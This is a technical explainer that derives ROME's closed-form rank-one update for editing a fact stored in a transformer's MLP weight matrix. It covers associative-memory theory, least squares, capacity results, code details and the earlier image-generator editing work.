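# The closed-form rank-one update for writing a key-value pair into an MLP weight matrix

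## What is edited, and in what sense is a weight matrix a memory?

Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, changes a single fact in a trained language model by altering one of the model's weight matrices. A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. What it has learned about the world is stored in its weights, which are large tables of numbers adjusted during training. Meng, Bau and colleagues showed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) that a formula can change one fact in one step. The formula takes a vector representing the fact's subject and another representing the new answer, and gives the exact numbers to add to the matrix.

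The formula solves a small optimization problem. It finds the matrix that returns the new answer for that one subject while changing the outputs for a large sample of other inputs as little as possible. Meng and colleagues took this problem from image generation. Two years earlier, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) had used it in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* to change rules inside a network that generates pictures of churches, so that it drew trees in place of the tops of towers. Both groups treat a weight matrix as a memory that stores pairs of vectors, an idea from 1972, and the whole derivation of the formula depends on that interpretation.

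### The matrix and the fact

The running example comes from Meng and colleagues. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The edit is meant to make it continue with "Paris" instead.

GPT-2 XL is a transformer, a stack of layers that passes along one vector per token, called the hidden state. Its hidden state has H = 1,600 entries. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes the standard layer as two components in sequence. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a two-layer feedforward block, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token's vector separately. Each component adds its output to the hidden state.

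Inside the MLP there are three steps. A first matrix multiplies the incoming vector and widens it from 1,600 entries to D = 6,400. A nonlinearity then acts on each of the 6,400 numbers separately, leaving large positive ones almost as they were and pushing negative ones to zero or close to it. Finally a second matrix, the down-projection W, brings the result back to 1,600 entries. With x for the incoming vector (after normalization), W₁ for the first matrix and σ for the nonlinearity:

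k = σ(W₁x),  output = Wk

The fourfold widening is typical, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). ROME edits only W, which has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, or about 10.2 million entries. The vector k that enters W at a given token is the key, and the vector Wk that comes out is the value. These are unrelated to the "keys" and "values" in attention.

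Two vectors specify the edit. The target key k* is the vector that enters W when the model processes the last token of the subject, here the "le" at the end of "Needle", averaged over a few different contexts. To find the target value v*, Meng and colleagues search numerically for an output that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's own output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones. From here on, we take both vectors as given.

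Meng and colleagues chose that token based on an experiment. They added noise to the subject's tokens in 1,000 factual statements, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the clean value of one component at a time. Restoring an MLP contribution at the last token of the subject recovered up to 6.6 points on average, with the peak in the middle layers, while restoring attention at the same token recovered 1.6.

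### Outer products, rank and squared error

The algebra needs only a few tools. The outer product abᵀ of two vectors is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of a times the j-th entry of b. Its effect on a third vector x is simple:

(abᵀ)x = a(b · x)

So the output always points along a, and the dot product of b and x sets its size. An input at right angles to b gives zero. An outer product thus turns the input's component along b into an output along a, and a linear memory is a sum of such outer products.

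The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Every row of abᵀ is a multiple of b, so its rank is one, which is the "rank-one" in ROME's name. A rank-one change to W can be written down with 1,600 + 6,400 = 8,000 numbers, while a general change takes 10.2 million.

Suppose the columns of a matrix K are the keys and the columns of a matrix V are the corresponding values. The weight matrix W produces the outputs WK, so the errors are the entries of V − WK. Least squares chooses the W that minimizes the sum of the squared errors, ‖V − WK‖². Here ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm, which measures the size of a matrix A as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This is the ordinary length of the vector formed by listing all the entries of A.

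### A memory made of outer products

In 1972 two people published nearly the same memory. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, had the brain in mind: one group of neurons projects to another, and each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, set out the mathematics of a network of signal-carrying elements and left neural systems aside. In both cases the weights end up as a sum of outer products, one for each stored pair (up to a scaling constant):

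W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

To recall a value, multiply by its key. For the first pair this gives

Wk₁ = v₁(k₁ · k₁) + v₂(k₂ · k₁) + … + vₙ(kₙ · k₁)

If every key has length one and is orthogonal to all the others, the first dot product is 1 and the rest are 0, so the output is exactly v₁. Adding one more outer product stores a new pair, and if its key is orthogonal to the old ones, the outputs for the old keys stay the same. This would be the ideal editing method if real keys met these conditions. A space with D dimensions has at most D mutually orthogonal directions, so GPT-2 XL's W could store at most 6,400 pairs this way.

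Overlapping keys cause errors well before that. Let k₁ stand for the Space Needle, with Seattle as its value v₁, and k₂ for the CN Tower, with Toronto as v₂. Because both are towers with observation decks, their keys might be similar. Suppose both keys have length one and their dot product is 0.6. The memory then returns v₁ + 0.6v₂ for k₁. Kohonen called the unwanted term, here 0.6v₂, crosstalk. Its coefficient depends only on the keys, so two landmarks whose keys overlap by a given amount interfere equally strongly whether they are in the same city or on different continents, though the interference does no harm when the city is the same.

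Anderson treated the same leftover as noise. He assumed that the stored patterns were uncorrelated and had mean zero, approximated the sum of all the other patterns as a normally distributed variable, and compared the strength of the wanted signal with this noise. In his model, recall gives the right pattern plus a calculable amount of noise that grows with the number of stored pairs. Much of the theory in 2026 still starts from this calculation.

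Each pair in such a memory is spread over the whole matrix, so one cannot point to the entries that hold it. In one simulation, Kohonen stored 140-point pictures in a network with 4,000 randomly placed connections, instead of the 19,600 in the complete matrix. Keys that resembled the stored pictures still retrieved them, with some gaps.

### When the keys overlap

Recall can be exact even when keys overlap. Suppose that keys have only two entries, with k₁ = (1, 0) for the Space Needle and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for the CN Tower. These have length one and a dot product of 0.6, as before. If W has v₁ as its first column and 1.25v₂ − 0.75v₁ as its second, then Wk₁ = v₁ and Wk₂ = 0.6v₁ + 0.8(1.25v₂ − 0.75v₁) = v₂. The −0.75v₁ term in the second column cancels the crosstalk. In general, exact recall requires linearly independent keys, which is a much milder condition than orthogonality, but the limit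 is still D pairs.

Adding a third key generally makes exact recall impossible. Let the Eiffel Tower have the key k₃ = (0, 1) and Paris as its value v₃. Since k₂ = 0.6k₁ + 0.8k₃, any matrix must map k₂ to 0.6 times its output for k₁ plus 0.8 times its output for k₃. Unless Toronto's vector happens to be that same mixture of Seattle's and Paris's, no matrix can get all three right. A language model is always in this position, because every token it reads sends a key into W, and there are soon more than 6,400 keys. Bau and colleagues credit Kohonen with the solution, which is to give up exact recall and choose the matrix with the least total squared error.

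Finding it takes one line of calculus. The derivative of ‖V − WK‖² with respect to W is −2(V − WK)Kᵀ, and at the minimum this must be zero. Rearranged, that gives the normal equations:

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

At the minimum, (V − WK)Kᵀ = 0, which means that the errors, summed over all the stored keys, do not rise and fall with any entry of the key. If they did, adjusting the column of W that multiplies that entry would reduce them further.

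The product KKᵀ is the second-moment matrix C, the sum of the outer products of the keys with themselves, and it comes back in every later step. For GPT-2 XL it is a table of 6,400 by 6,400 numbers that records how strongly each pair of key entries goes together. When the stored keys span all D dimensions, C has an inverse and the solution is

W = VKᵀC⁻¹

Here VKᵀ is the sum v₁k₁ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ, which is the 1972 memory. The least-squares memory therefore multiplies the incoming key by C⁻¹, then looks it up in this sum as before. The multiplication shrinks directions that many keys share and stretches rare ones, so the lookup depends more on what distinguishes a key from the others. The vector C⁻¹k* in ROME's formula comes from this multiplication.

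If the keys do not span the input space, C has no inverse and many matrices minimize the error. Of these, W = VK⁺ has the smallest Frobenius norm, where K⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. If the keys are linearly independent, the minimum error is zero. When C is invertible, VK⁺ equals VKᵀC⁻¹.

The mismatch e = 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₃ − v₂ is the amount by which Toronto differs from the required mixture. The least-squares matrix maps the Space Needle to v₁ − 0.3e, the CN Tower to v₂ + 0.5e and the Eiffel Tower to v₃ − 0.4e. All three outputs are slightly off because the method divides the unavoidable error among them. Making the output for one tower exact now requires changing the others, so the problem is to change them as little as possible.

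### Did training build such a memory?

Training adjusted all of GPT-2 XL's weights together to predict text. Nobody computed W by solving the normal equations for a list of keys and values, so treating W as a solution of them needs justification.

Any weight matrix W is, in a nearly trivial sense, a perfect memory of its own behaviour. If K holds the keys collected by running text through the model, and V is defined as the outputs W already gives, V = WK, then W satisfies the normal equations with zero error. Meng and colleagues likewise say that any linear operation can work as a key–value store. This view requires no assumption about facts. It is enough for leaving other outputs unchanged, because the outputs to preserve are the current ones, whether or not they are correct.

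Trained weights also have a closer link to the sums of 1972. When gradient descent (the usual training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce prediction error) updates a matrix that multiplies an input k, the change is an outer product of an error signal with k, summed over the tokens in the batch. After training, W is therefore its random starting point plus a long sum of outer products. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) makes this point for any linear layer trained by gradient descent, and expresses the layer as a function of its training data. The "values" in this sum are corrections to errors, and the "keys" are vectors from earlier stages of training, when the first matrix was different too, so the sum should not be read as a list of facts.

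A much stronger claim than either of these is that W stores the pair for Space Needle and Seattle as an item that one can find and replace. Algebra cannot establish this. Meng and colleagues proposed it as a hypothesis and devised ROME partly to test it.

### Neurons as slots

An earlier and better-known account of the MLP as a memory, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020), instead treats each of the D hidden units, or neurons, as one storage slot. The key is the neuron's row of the first matrix, which determines what input activates the neuron. The value is the neuron's column of W. The MLP's output is the sum of all the values, each weighted by its neuron's activation.

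The two accounts use the word "key" for different objects. Geva and colleagues use it for a fixed row of weights, the same length as the hidden state. Meng and colleagues use it for the vector of all 6,400 activations at one token, which changes with the text. Geva and colleagues call this vector the input's memory coefficients.

Geva and colleagues tested the slot view on a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled 160 neurons, ten from each layer, and gave graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average; one neuron in the sixth layer responded to military text that ended in "base" or "bases". The evidence that each value stores a next word was weaker. They compared the token ranked highest for each value with the token that actually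 followed the neuron's top fragment. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers, and in the upper layers they matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still a small share.

Their measurements also show why it is hard to assign a fact to a single neuron. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least about 68% of the examples, the layer's combined output gave the highest score to a token that no individual neuron in the layer scored highest.

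The accounts are algebraically closer than they look. Let eᵢ be the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. W equals the sum of its columns, each multiplied by the matching eᵢᵀ. This sum is an outer-product memory with 6,400 orthonormal keys and no crosstalk. In the slot view, the items in the memory are these axis-aligned keys. Meng and colleagues allow any direction in the 6,400-dimensional space to be an item, and they say explicitly that their hypothesis departs from the per-neuron view.

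The difference matters for editing. Replacing one neuron's column is also a rank-one change, but it alters the output for every input that activates the neuron, in proportion to the activation. If GPT-2 XL resembles the model that Geva and colleagues studied, those inputs make up a sizeable part of all text. An edit aimed at the direction k* can change all 6,400 columns slightly, in a way that makes the effects mostly cancel for other keys. ROME's formula does not use the slot view, but some interpretability work still does, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* starts from it.

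### How many pairs fit

A weight matrix can return arbitrary values exactly for at most D keys, which must be linearly independent. It can store many more pairs if the retrieved vectors only have to be accurate enough for the correct token to score highest, which is usually all a language model requires.

How much more became clear in 2026. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, consider a square matrix with d rows and d columns and n pairs to store. Keys and values are independent random vectors with Gaussian entries of equal variance, scaled to a length of about one. To read the memory, multiply a key by W and take the dot product of the output with each of the n values; recall succeeds if the right value scores highest, and it must succeed for all n keys at once. Barnfield and colleagues prove that, as n and d grow, the dividing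 line is

d² = 2n log n

with the natural logarithm. If d² is larger than this by any fixed proportion, a suitable matrix exists with probability approaching one. If it is smaller, with probability approaching one there is no such matrix, however one chooses it.

The number comes from Anderson's noise calculation, with the added requirement that the right value outscore all n − 1 others. In a plain sum of outer products, the right value scores about 1. Each of the other stored pairs adds a random contribution with variance of about 1/d² to every score, so with n pairs the crosstalk has a standard deviation of about √n/d. The largest of n Gaussian variables lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, so the highest competing score is about √(2 log n) · √n/d. Setting this equal to 1 gives the formula.

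The plain sum does not reach this threshold. It needs d² to exceed 8n log n, because between 2n log n and 8n log n it works well for almost all keys but fails on a few. Barnfield and colleagues close the gap by reserving a small block of coordinates for extra rank-one corrections, one for each failing key. The proof therefore also uses rank-one updates to make repairs, but under much easier conditions than ROME's, since the corrections go into a part of the matrix that holds nothing else.

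A square matrix with d = 1,600 could store about 110,000 pairs by this formula, and about 31,000 as a plain sum of outer products. It could recall at most 1,600 pairs exactly.

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, reached the same constant using methods from statistical physics. They gave each key its own separate set of competitors, solved that simpler problem, and argued that the original must have the same capacity. Barnfield and colleagues have since proved this for unrestricted matrices in the revised version of their paper. In Giorlandino and colleagues' simulations, trained matrices stored somewhat more than the formula predicts, because the formula becomes accurate only very slowly as the number of pairs grows. They also found that in the best matrices, the scores of wrong answers keep their ordinary Gaussian spread, while each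 right score sits just above the expected maximum of the competing scores. In the plain sum, the right scores vary widely, with many well above that level and a few below it.

A matrix can store still more pairs if the right value only has to rank near the top. This is possible with n proportional to d², although the right value can't then rank first for every key. Barnfield and colleagues also give a formula for this case, using a criterion that compares the right value's score with the average score of its strongest competitors. For a list of the top 1%, the formula gives roughly 0.12d² pairs, with a vanishing fraction of failures.

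None of these figures is the capacity of the matrix that ROME edits. W in GPT-2 XL is four times as wide as it is tall. Its keys come out of a nonlinearity that removes most negative numbers, so they cannot be Gaussian with mean zero, and its outputs pass through many more layers before the model picks a token. The theorems also allow the whole matrix to be chosen to fit all n pairs, whereas ROME modifies an already trained matrix to produce an exact output for one key. The result about narrow margins is the most likely to carry over. If training leaves the right answers only just ahead of the wrong ones, as in the best matrices of Giorlandino and colleagues, a small amount of new crosstalk from an edit could make some of those answers wrong.

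Real keys are correlated, but Giorlandino and colleagues point out that correlated Gaussian keys have the same capacity as uncorrelated ones, provided that they vary in every dimension, because a well-chosen W can undo the correlations. In the least-squares memory, C⁻¹ makes this correction. The plain sum of outer products lacks it, so every overlap between keys causes crosstalk. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) examines how the geometry of the keys governs crosstalk in such a sum when the keys pass through a random nonlinear map before being stored.

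## How is the rank-one formula derived?

An edit makes one exception to the least-squares compromise: the new matrix Ŵ must return v* for k* exactly. Among all the matrices that do so, it should fit the stored pairs best:

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

The keys stay fixed while Ŵ varies, because the model computes every key at this layer before it uses W. For GPT-2 XL, the problem has about 10.2 million unknowns (the entries of Ŵ) and 1,600 equations (one for each entry of v*).

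The problem can be solved one row at a time, because row i of Ŵ alone determines the i-th entry of every output. The squared error and the constraint therefore split by row, which gives 1,600 separate problems, each with 6,400 unknowns and one constraint equation. These problems share the same K and k* and differ only in their target values.

Meng and colleagues derive the solution in an appendix and present it as a review of a classical result. The steps below follow their derivation.

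### From the Lagrangian to the update

Lagrange's method requires that no small change that respects the constraint can lower the error. This is a weaker condition than the zero gradient of an ordinary minimum. The gradient generally can't be zero here because the matrix with zero gradient is the old W, which gives the wrong output for k*. The constraint fixes the dot product of row i with k*, so the permitted changes to that row are those orthogonal to k*. The gradient for that row must therefore be k* times some number Λᵢ. The vector Λ contains all 1,600 of these numbers.

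The Lagrangian puts the error and the constraint into one function:

L(Ŵ, Λ) = ½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk* − v*)

The factor ½ only serves to cancel a 2. Setting the derivative with respect to Λ to zero gives back the constraint. In the derivative with respect to Ŵ, the first term contributes (ŴK − V)Kᵀ, as it did for the normal equations. In the second term, the entry in row i and column j of Ŵ appears multiplied by Λᵢ and by the j-th entry of k*, so the contribution is the outer product −Λk*ᵀ. Setting the sum to zero gives

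ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

These are the normal equations with one extra term. The term allows the sum, over the stored keys, of each error vector times its transposed key to be nonzero, but every row of that sum must be a multiple of k*ᵀ.

The old matrix satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Subtracting this and writing C for KKᵀ leaves

(Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ

The stored values V have dropped out, so the edit does not require knowing them. (With V = WK, the objective compares ŴK with WK, the form from which later work starts.) Meng and colleagues now assume that C has an inverse. Multiplying by it on the right, and using the symmetry of C, gives

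Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ = W + Λuᵀ

Only Λ is still unknown, and the constraint determines it. Apply both sides to k*:

v* = Ŵk* = Wk* + Λ(uᵀk*)

The product uᵀk* is a single number, the key score q = k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. The difference v* − Wk* is the residual r. Hence Λ = r/q, and the complete formula is

Ŵ = W + r(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

We can divide by q because it is not zero. Since k* = Cu, q also equals uᵀCu, which is the sum of the squared dot products of u with the stored keys. That sum is zero only if u is orthogonal to every stored key, which is impossible when u is nonzero and the keys span the space.

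The residual r determines the direction in which outputs move, while the vector u determines which inputs are affected and by how much. Dividing by q makes the shift at k* exactly r. Each multiplier Λᵢ is the rate at which the smallest achievable value of ½‖ŴK − V‖² rises as the i-th entry of v* increases.

Multiplying C by any positive constant does not change the edit, because it divides both u and q by that constant. C can therefore be either a sum or an average over the sampled keys.

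### Why the change has rank one

Nobody restricted the search to rank-one changes. The problem allows every matrix of the same shape as W, and the best one happens to differ from W by an outer product. (If W already returns v* for k*, then r is zero and nothing changes.)

Each row has to satisfy one new equation, which always involves the same k*. The stored keys, which determine how much error a given change to a row causes, are also the same for every row. So for all 1,600 rows, moving along u satisfies the new equation with the least error, and the rows differ only in how far they move.

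With several target keys, each row would have to satisfy several equations, and the change to that row would be a linear combination of several directions. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) gives the same derivation for that case, using a matrix Λ with one column per edit.

### Why there is no other minimum

The Lagrange condition finds a candidate, and it takes a further argument to show that nothing does better. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, give one for a more general problem; applied to the objective above, it takes only a few lines. Any competing matrix can be written as Ŵ + D, and since it too must return v* for k*, Dk* = 0. Its error is

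‖(Ŵ + D)K − V‖² = ‖ŴK − V‖² + 2⟨ŴK − V, DK⟩ + ‖DK‖²

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The middle term contains the same quantity as the derivative above:

⟨ŴK − V, DK⟩ = ⟨(ŴK − V)Kᵀ, D⟩ = ⟨Λk*ᵀ, D⟩ = Λᵀ(Dk*) = 0

So the competitor's objective is higher by ‖DK‖², and the two tie only if D maps every stored key to zero. If the keys span all 6,400 dimensions (equivalently, if C is invertible), only D = 0 does this, so the minimum is unique. If they don't, D can be nonzero along a direction orthogonal to all the keys without changing the objective, as long as Dk* = 0. Whether the keys span the space depends on the text that supplies them.

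The squared error weights all 1,600 output entries equally, but a small error in one output direction might change the model's predictions much more than a large error in another. Kwon and colleagues therefore also weight the output errors with a matrix G. In their setting, G comes from K-FAC, an approximation to the model's curvature, and measures how strongly the training loss responds to changes in each output direction. The weighting does not change the optimal update. In the Lagrangian version of their proof, the multiplier gains a factor of G and the update gains a factor of G⁻¹, so the two cancel.

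Considering each row separately again makes it plausible that G does not change the solution. If G only assigns each row its own positive weight, each row's objective is multiplied by that weight, which does not change where its minimum is. A general G is equivalent to such weights after a rotation of the output space.

This result requires the same G to apply at every key, but in a real model the sensitive output directions could well depend on the text. For the minimum to be unique, G must also give some weight to every output direction. The proposition in the main text of *Moir* claims uniqueness even for a G that ignores some directions, but the appendix correctly restricts the claim to a G that ignores none.

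### An example with two dimensions

Let the old keys be (1, 0) and (1, 1), and let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Writing matrices row by row,

C = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[1, 1], [1, 1]] = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

C⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]

The edit should make the output for k* = (1, 0) equal to v* = (1, 2). The ingredients of the formula are:

- u = C⁻¹k* = (1, −1)
- q = u · k* = 1
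- r = v* − Wk* = (1, 2) − (1, 0) = (0, 2)

The change ruᵀ/q is [[0, 0], [2, −2]], so

Ŵ = [[1, 0], [2, −1]]

This matrix maps (1, 0) to (1, 2), as required. It maps (1, 1) to (1, 1), as W did, because u is orthogonal to (1, 1).

The simplest update that satisfies the constraint is rk*ᵀ/(k*ᵀk*), which uses k* itself as the direction. It gives [[1, 0], [2, 1]] and also maps (1, 0) to (1, 2), but it moves the output for (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (1, 3). Because the two keys overlap, both outputs shift by the same amount. The simple update has the smallest Frobenius norm of all the changes that satisfy the constraint. ROME's change has a squared norm of 8 instead of 4 because it minimizes the change in the outputs for the stored keys, not the change in the weights. The two updates coincide when C is a multiple of the identity, which would mean that the keys are spread evenly over all directions.

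One can check the answer without Lagrange multipliers. The first row of W already gives the right output, so it stays as it is. If the second row is (a, b), the constraint requires a = 2. That leaves b. The second entry of the output for (1, 1) is a + b, which should stay at 1, so b = −1.

With only two independent keys in two dimensions, the edit can spare (1, 1) completely. Add a third old key, (0, 1), and it no longer can. Now C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], u = (2/3, −1/3), q = 2/3 and Λ = r/q = (0, 3), which gives

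Ŵ = [[1, 0], [2, 0]]

The output for (1, 0) is (1, 2) again. The output for (1, 1) moves from (1, 1) to (1, 2), and the output for (0, 1) moves from (0, 1) to (0, 0). These two outputs are each off by 1, so their total squared error is 2. The simple update doesn't change the output for (0, 1) but shifts the output for (1, 1) by 2, so the total squared error is 4.

In both versions, the target key k* was also one of the old keys, with the old output (1, 0). The constraint fixes the new output for k*, so that pair adds a squared error of 4 to the objective whatever Ŵ is. This constant doesn't change which Ŵ minimizes the objective. For the same reason, editing a fact about the Space Needle doesn't require removing mentions of it from the text that supplies the preserved keys.

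### One linear system

The only expensive part of the formula is u = C⁻¹k*, and it does not require computing an inverse. The vector u is the solution of

Cu = k*

which for GPT-2 XL means 6,400 linear equations in 6,400 unknowns. The usual method is to factor C once into a triangular matrix and its transpose, which takes roughly 44 billion multiplications. Each new k* then takes about 41 million. C depends on the model, the layer and the sample of text, but not on the fact, so the same factors serve for any number of separate edits to the original model at that layer. Once u is known, q takes one dot product, and the update takes one outer product.

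The same procedure appears in numerical analysis. *Solving large linear least squares problems with linear equality constraints* (2021) gives an algorithm that solves the problem without constraints, then solves one linear system for each constraint, then solves a small system for the multipliers. The first step usually takes most of the computation, and ROME avoids it by treating the trained matrix W as the unconstrained solution.

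In a copy of the ROME code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the file *compute u* inverts C, saves the inverse for later edits, multiplies it by k* and scales the product to length one to get u. The scaling doesn't change the edit, because the length of u appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Another file, *compute v*, finds Λ by dividing the difference between the target and current outputs by the dot product of the current key and u. One setting makes the code skip the multiplication by C⁻¹ and use k* as the direction, which gives the simple update from the example.

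Unlike the derivation, the code computes the key in two ways. To find u, *compute u* averages the key over a number of contexts. To find Λ, *compute v* uses the key and the current output from the edit prompt alone. The edited matrix therefore returns v* exactly for the key in that prompt, but the direction of the update comes from the averaged key. When the two keys differ, the result is generally not the constrained minimum for either.

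Meng and colleagues report that a complete ROME edit of GPT-2 XL, including the search for v*, takes about two seconds on one GPU.

### Where the direction came from

The direction C⁻¹k* comes from Bau and colleagues, who wanted to change a rule in an image generator using one or a few examples. The standard approach is to adjust all the weights until the output matches the examples, with a penalty for changes to other images. They found that a network edited this way fits the examples but doesn't generalize from them. So they edited a single layer and measured both the edit's success and its damage at that layer's output instead of in finished images.

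The layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same weights at every location in the image. In one of these layers, the key is a list of 512 feature values at one location. The value is a patch of three by three locations with 256 features each, or 2,304 numbers. Seen this way, the layer is a matrix with 2,304 rows and 512 columns, so the derivation above applies to it.

Bau and colleagues point out that the direction u depends only on the key and C, and that the new value affects only Λ. Their editing program therefore lets the user specify the value and the direction separately. In one case, a user pasted a hat onto one horse to set the value, then marked the heads of four other horses to set the direction. The edited generator put hats on horses in various poses.

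To get one direction from several marked keys, the program first rescales the space so that the generator's keys are spread equally in all directions. It then finds the direction along which the marked keys are strongest and converts that direction back to the original space. For a single key, this again gives the direction of C⁻¹k*.

They could not use the formula for Λ because a block in their generators adds biases and applies normalization and other nonlinear steps after the multiplication by W. The condition that the block should return v* is therefore no longer a linear equation in Ŵ. They kept the form W + Λuᵀ and searched numerically for the vector Λ that brings the block's actual output closest to v*. Their appendix includes the closed form for a linear layer but notes that they do not use it in practice. The derivation strictly justifies u only for linear layers, so for these generators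 the direction is a well-motivated approximation.

ROME avoids the difficulty because its target value is the output of the down-projection itself, before any nonlinearity, so Meng and colleagues could solve for Λ. Researchers still search for Λ numerically in image models. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* to repair image classifiers, such as those in which an attacker has planted a pattern that triggers a wrong label. They take k* from an image that contains the pattern and v* from the same image without it, fix the direction at C⁻¹k*, and optimize Λ.

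### Does restricting the direction help?

Bau and colleagues compared edits with and without the restriction to a fixed set of directions. One edit gave faces an open-mouthed smile, another replaced church domes with pointed spires, and a third replaced the domes with trees. They generated 10,000 images for each edit. An automatic classifier counted the smiling faces, and a segmentation program measured what share of the dome pixels had changed into the desired object. To measure unwanted change, they used LPIPS, which compares two images by the responses they produce in an image-recognition network and is zero for identical images. They masked the mouth or the domes so that the score reflected only the parts that should have stayed the same.

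One way to impose the restriction is to search for Λ directly. The preferred method lets the whole layer change freely for ten steps at a time, then removes the part of the change outside the allowed directions.

| Method | Smiling faces | LPIPS | Dome to spire | LPIPS | Dome to tree | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed directions, by repeated removal | 84% | 0.04 | 92% | 0.02 | 49% | 0.03 |
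| Fixed directions, direct search for Λ | 87% | 0.14 | 80% | 0.10 | 59% | 0.13 |
| One layer, any direction | 91% | 0.30 | 81% | 0.29 | 41% | 0.45 |
| All weights | 86% | 0.40 | 41% | 0.36 | 10% | 0.31 |

With the preferred method, the restriction reduced unwanted change from 0.30 to 0.04 for the smiles and from 0.29 to 0.02 for the spires. The unedited generator already produced 78% smiling faces, and the restricted edit added about 6 percentage points, compared with about 13 for the unrestricted one. Some of the reduction in unwanted change for the smiles may therefore reflect a weaker edit. That doesn't apply to the spires, because the restricted edit converted more of the domes. Human judges comparing pairs of images found the unrestricted version more realistic in only 7% of cases for the smiles and 38% for the spires.

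We can learn little about ROME's formula from these numbers, because none of the edits used it. Every Λ came from a numerical search in a nonlinear layer of an image generator, and although the tree edit was rank-one, the spire edit allowed ten directions. The direct search for Λ is the closest counterpart to ROME's method. Its unwanted change was several times that of the preferred method, though still well below that of the unrestricted edits. Both restricted methods can reach the same matrices, so their results presumably differ because of how each search proceeds. ROME does not need to search for Λ, because with one key and a linear layer only one Λ satisfies the constraint. The comparison supports limiting an edit to directions computed from the key statistics, but whether this works for facts in a language model has to be tested separately.

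Another experiment by Bau and colleagues bears on whether to treat directions or individual neurons as the units of memory. The church generator sometimes drew watermarks like those on stock photographs. In 1,000 images, they counted 64 in the middle of the picture and 26 at the bottom. Switching off the 30 neurons most closely associated with the watermark text removed all 64 in the middle but left 6 at the bottom. Switching off 60 neurons left 4 and began to distort the churches. A rank-one change removed all the watermarks and barely affected the rest of the image, even though its target value came from an image that the 30-neuron method had cleaned.

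## What does the edit do to all other inputs?

The matrix W processes every token of every text, so an edit aimed at the Space Needle also changes the outputs for recipes and computer code. To find the change for any key k, multiply the update by it:

Ŵk − Wk = r(uᵀk)/q = r · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The fraction is the interference ratio α(k). *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio to study how far an edit made in English carries over to other languages.

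The edit adds αr to the output for each input. At k*, α is 1, so the output changes by r. Where α is 0.1, it changes by a tenth of r, and where α is −0.1, it changes by a tenth of r in the opposite direction. For the Space Needle, r is the difference between an output that leads to "Paris" and one that leads to "Seattle", and the edit adds some multiple of this difference to the output at every affected token. The effect on later layers depends on the rest of the hidden state, so at a token in a recipe it may have nothing to do with Paris.

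Keys with k*ᵀC⁻¹k = 0 keep their outputs exactly. In GPT-2 XL, these keys form a 6,399-dimensional subspace of the 6,400-dimensional key space, but a real key will rarely satisfy the equation exactly. According to *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024), an edit is lossless only if a coefficient of this kind is zero for the other stored pairs. The coefficient can't be zero for every preserved key when those keys span the space. The best possible case is the earlier toy example, where k* was the only old key whose output changed.

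Since neither u nor q depends on v*, one can compute α for any text before choosing the new answer. Bau and colleagues similarly used the dot product with the update direction to pick their illustrations. From 1,000 random images, they showed the twelve with the highest scores, which were the most relevant to the feature the user had marked.

### Why shared directions count for less

An ordinary dot product would be a poor measure of whether two keys belong together, because many keys have a lot in common whatever the text is about. The factor C⁻¹ corrects for this. C is symmetric, so the space has D mutually orthogonal directions e₁, e₂, … (the eigenvectors of C) along which C only multiplies by a number σᵢ. That number is the sum of the squared components of the preserved keys along eᵢ. Written in these directions,

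k*ᵀC⁻¹k = (e₁ · k*)(e₁ · k)/σ₁ + (e₂ · k*)(e₂ · k)/σ₂ + …

A direction in which many keys are large has a large σᵢ, so it contributes little to the sum. The ordinary dot product is the same sum without the divisions.

Suppose half of all tokens produce the key (10, 1) and the other half (10, −1), so only the second entry distinguishes them. The averaged matrix Σ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The two keys have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the simple update rk*ᵀ/(k*ᵀk*) with k* = (10, 1) would also move the output for (10, −1) by 98% of r. With Σ, the numerator of the interference ratio is 100/100 − 1/1 = 0, so the output for (10, −1) doesn't change.

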